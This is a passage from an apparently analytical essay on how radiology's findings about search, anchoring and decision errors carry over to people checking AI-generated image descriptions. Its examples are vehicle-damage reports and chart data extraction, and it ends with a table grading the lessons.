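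Some false statements still require a full search. A checker can reject "The lungs are clear" only by finding an abnormality somewhere in the lungs. If there is a nodule, the checker has to search for it just as if the draft had said nothing about the lungs. Radiology's findings about search therefore apply least to claims about one small place, and more to claims that cover more of the image.

### Can a plausible claim change what the checker sees?

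A claim that sends the checker to the right place may also influence what they conclude there. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested an extreme version of this. They showed 27 radiologists, some of them trainees, a randomly generated percentage and presented it as another radiologist's estimate of the chance that the next mammogram showed cancer. The radiologists gave their own estimate before seeing the mammogram and a final one after viewing it.

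Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The first 12 radiologists' final estimates separated cancers from benign cases no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.46. For the other 15, the area was 0.48 when they saw a number and 0.71 when they did not.

Branch and colleagues conclude that the radiologists disregarded the evidence in the mammograms, but noise could also explain the result. A random number that pushes each estimate up or down adds noise, which moves the area towards 0.5 even when radiologists also use what they see. The first group completed only 12 trials each, and some mammograms appeared for just a fifth of a second. The procedure also made the radiologists commit themselves before seeing anything, which checkers don't normally do. The experiment is good evidence that a prior opinion can shift a judgement, but it can't show whether the number changed what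 the radiologists saw or only the estimate they gave.

Errors in everyday practice also suggest that earlier reports influence later ones. Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, reviewed delayed diagnoses and found that radiologists often repeated an error on later examinations. This happened in 196 cases, or 30%, according to AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams*. Some radiologists may have been following the earlier report, a tendency known as satisfaction of report. But an abnormality that one radiologist has missed is likely to be hard to see, so others would miss some even without reading the report.

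*Let us talk about mistakes* recommends forming one's own impression before looking at either earlier reports or computer suggestions. That advice has had mixed results with AI, as the mammography experiments showed.

A specific statement in an AI output shows the reviewer where to look, but it can also sway their judgement of what they see. Radiology's findings about where people fail to look therefore apply poorly to checking false statements, while its findings about how people dismiss what they have looked at apply better.

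### Three differences with no counterpart in radiology

Training can make a model's errors harder to spot on average by removing the obvious ones faster than the elusive ones, whereas catching obvious tumours doesn't make future tumours harder to see. Pang and colleagues found that obvious errors declined faster in all three models they trained for accuracy alone. In one example, the training corrected a claim that someone was throwing to the left, but the model still described a black beanie as a beret. A catch rate measured before such training would probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch afterwards, even though there would be fewer errors to catch.

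An update can also suddenly change the errors a model makes. A new scanner changes how disease looks but not the disease itself, and the hospital can train its staff before using the machine. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, Elnaeem (2026) notes that updates to ultrasound software can alter its performance and recommends that departments recheck the software's measurements after each version change.

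Checkers' habits could mislead them after a model update. If they have learned that a model often reports fluid that isn't there but rarely misses nodules, they will look for the wrong errors when a new version does the reverse. Tests that use seeded errors copied from the old version would hide the problem, because checkers would still catch those errors.

The third difference is that the model may be more accurate than the person checking it, whereas a hospital's second reader is usually at least as skilled as the first. A less accurate checker can make the model's output worse by changing statements that were right.

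Suppose a model gets 1% of 10,000 statements wrong and the checker corrects 70 of those 100 errors. If the checker also introduces errors into more than 70 of the 9,900 correct statements, or about 0.7%, the final text contains more errors than the original. If the model gets only 0.1% wrong and the checker still corrects 70% of the errors, that threshold falls to about 0.07%. A checker should therefore be more certain before changing anything when the model is more accurate.

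When readers in Khoobi and colleagues' study edited the AI's entries, they lowered its agreement with experts on average. A trial that Sánchez reviews suggests that people may also fail to benefit from a model that is better than they are. Physicians scored 76% on written diagnostic cases with the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That trial tested reasoning about text, so it doesn't show how often people wrongly overrule a model about an image.

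The gap may widen if people lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez also describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods, so something other than AI may have changed between them.

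These findings don't mean people should defer to the model whenever they disagree with it. Sánchez proposes that clinicians treat its output as one item of evidence and verify any disagreement. When a reviewer objects to an AI draft, someone could check the image again, preferably without knowing which answer came from the model.

### How reliable are the radiology studies?

A finding can't safely carry over to AI review if it doesn't hold in radiology itself. Most of the experiments took place outside normal clinical work, and people may read differently when they know no patient depends on the result. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some they had originally read in the clinic. They performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

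Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two may be compatible. Evans's radiologists may have been more willing to call a case abnormal in the laboratory, which would reduce misses without making them better readers overall. The earlier radiologists may also have had more information in the clinic. Soh and colleagues note that in two studies where readers did better in the clinic, they had computer-aided detection or extra images only there.

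Soh and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving readers the same information in the clinic and in the test. Each reader reinterpreted 200 mammograms that they had already reported in the clinic. Agreement between the two readings ranged from 0.69 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions reached 0.77, so moving from the clinic to a test changed the results only a little more than rereading did.

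Readers tended to score higher in the tests than in clinical practice, and the researchers suspect that higher sensitivity was responsible. The choice of cases could explain much of this. For each reader, the researchers aimed to include ten cancers the reader had caught and ten the reader had missed, which set clinical sensitivity at about 50%, almost certainly below the readers' normal rate. If some of the misses were random, readers would catch some of those cancers on a second reading in any setting.

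Many of the newer studies of AI are also small and artificial. Wolfe explains that radiologists are busy and hard to recruit. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays. A nodule or mass was present in 120 of them, a far higher share than in normal work. The researchers fixed the sensitivity and specificity of the software's boxes at 80%.

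Readers probably miss a smaller share of disease when a study includes more of it than they would see in practice, and they probably follow the AI less when it makes errors more often than it would in practice. Simulated AI lets researchers give right and wrong advice on the same image, but the researchers choose the mistakes, which may be more or less convincing than a real system's.

The difference between two conditions in the same study is therefore a better guide to AI checking than either rate alone. In Taib's study, using AI made readers miss more of the cancers that the AI had missed. That effect is more likely to carry over to AI review than the exact share of those cancers they caught, 39%. The same caution applies to the catch rates of Pang's lay participants, because most of the sentences they saw were false.

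### Checking a description of a damaged car

An insurance claims handler might receive photographs of a car and an AI report of the damage. *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment* (Hogale, Pai and Ravi, 2026) tested such reports with small open models. When a model had only the photograph, 78 of its 100 reports described damage of a type or in a place that the human labels did not support. Adding an outline of the damage and a written summary reduced this to 31. The outlines seem to have come from human annotators, so outlines drawn by software might help less. Leading models would probably make fewer errors, and the study did not test human checkers.

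An even smaller model mistook reflections for damage and missed long scratches. If a report mentions a dent in the rear door that is really a reflection, the handler can easily find the spot. The hard part is deciding whether a curved patch of light is a dent, much as a radiologist must decide whether a faint shadow is a nodule. Radiology's evidence on decision errors is therefore relevant here, but its evidence on incomplete search is not.

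The handler has usually read the customer's account too, which could encourage them to see a dent. The account could also mislead the model. When Hogale and colleagues gave their model only the customer's description and no photograph, 92 of its 100 reports contained unsupported damage. So if the account and the AI report both mention a dent, the handler should not count them as independent evidence.

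Finding a scratch that the report omitted is much closer to radiology's problem, since the handler has to search every visible panel. A handler concentrating on the rear door may also miss a cracked headlight, just as radiologists counting nodules missed a breast mass. Hogale and colleagues counted only unsupported damage, so a report that left out every scratch could have passed their test.

The handler may eventually learn the truth from a repair shop, but this feedback could be skewed toward omissions, because customers have much more reason to complain when a report leaves out damage than when it lists damage that isn't there. Handlers who learn mainly from complaints might get better at finding omissions but keep approving false statements.

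### Checking figures read from a scanned chart

Suppose instead that a model reads a scanned line chart and produces a table of monthly sales, which a person has to check. The checker knows how many values to expect, so an omission is easy to find. If the chart shows 12 months and the table has 11 rows, a month is missing. Radiologists don't know how many abnormalities to expect on an X-ray.

That helps because chart-reading models often leave values out. In the error analysis of *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026), missing values made up 22–42% and wrong values 19–40%, depending on the model, while wrong labels made up at most 1.4%. Area charts, where filled regions can hide one another, were the hardest. Google's Gemini scored 79 out of 100 on them, compared with 95 on grouped bar charts.

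Wrong values are harder to spot because a wrong number can look as plausible as a right one. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) found that models typically smoothed over sudden spikes, miscounted the digits in large numbers and became less accurate towards the end of a table. Checkers could use these findings to decide where to look. A checker who sees "47" in the table before judging the height of the line may also be biased towards 47, as Branch's radiologists were towards the number on their screen.

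In the same study, 12 people checked values with software that placed each one on the original chart as a movable marker. If a value was wrong, its marker appeared off the line, and the person dragged it into place. Charts with six values took an average of 31 seconds, and charts with 15 took less than two seconds longer. People spent most of that time on calibration, which involved marking two points on the axes. An experimenter confirmed that each chart was accurate before the participant moved on, so the study can't show how many errors people would have missed by themselves. *ChartRevive* (2026) also uses an overlay for checking.

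An overlay lets people compare positions instead of numbers, which they can do almost at a glance. However, it could still hide a scaling error. One participant suggested that the software should find the calibration points automatically. If the software also read the axis values and dropped a zero from each, every marker could sit exactly on the line while every number in the table was ten times too small. A person who calibrates the chart by hand might notice the error.

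Double reading may also suit charts well. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, 412 students looked for planted errors in data copied from 20 sheets. Double entry, which means entering the data a second time and comparing the two versions, was substantially more accurate than checking by eye or reading aloud, though slower than reading aloud by oneself. When students using double entry left errors, they had made the two versions match each other instead of the original, and they sometimes introduced new errors. Someone checking an AI's chart figures could likewise read the values from the chart without seeing the model's table, and a different person could settle any mismatch by checking the chart again.

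Checking the car and checking the chart both involve comparing text with an image. But radiology's lessons about search matter much more for the car, because better software can remove most of the searching when checking the chart.

### Grading the lessons

The table grades the main lessons separately for radiologists who use AI and for lay people who check image descriptions. "Tested" means researchers have studied the lesson with real or simulated AI outputs, "plausible" means the mechanism should carry over but nobody appears to have tested it, and "doubtful" means there is good reason to expect the lesson to fail. A tested lesson may still be uncertain. Sánchez uses a stricter scale, on which a single simulated reading experiment counts only as a "signal".

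| Lesson | Radiologists using AI | Lay people checking descriptions | Reason for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing AI findings can worsen a person's own judgement | Tested | Plausible | Radiologists missed more cancers that the AI had missed |
| Some false statements are much harder to catch than others | Plausible | Tested | The Fudan volunteers caught some almost always and others rarely |
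| Omissions are harder to catch than false statements | Plausible | Plausible | An omission requires an open-ended search |
| People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare | Plausible | Plausible | Many search tasks show the effect, but not all |
| Correcting one error makes a later omission easier to miss | Plausible | Plausible | A first finding has this effect in X-rays and laboratory searches |
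| Correcting one error makes another false statement easier to miss | Doubtful | Doubtful | Each sentence prompts a new look |
| Forming one's own view before seeing the AI output helps | Tested, with mixed results | Plausible | It reduced misses in one mammogram task but barely reduced wrong answers in another |
| Two independent checkers catch more errors than one | Plausible | Plausible | The gain depends on how many errors both would miss |
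| Checking can make an accurate output worse | Tested | Plausible | Readers lowered the accuracy of AI entries on chest X-rays |
| The 1978 split between search, recognition and decision errors applies | Doubtful | Doubtful | It varies between types of scan, and named claims reduce searching |
| Showing people where they have looked reduces misses | Doubtful | Doubtful | Recent laboratory experiments found no benefit |

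The grades for correcting an error are the most open to dispute, because a checker still thinking about one correction could also miss a false statement in the next sentence. But that sentence contains something new to check, while nothing in the output points to an omission, so a checker who feels they have already found the problem can stop looking.
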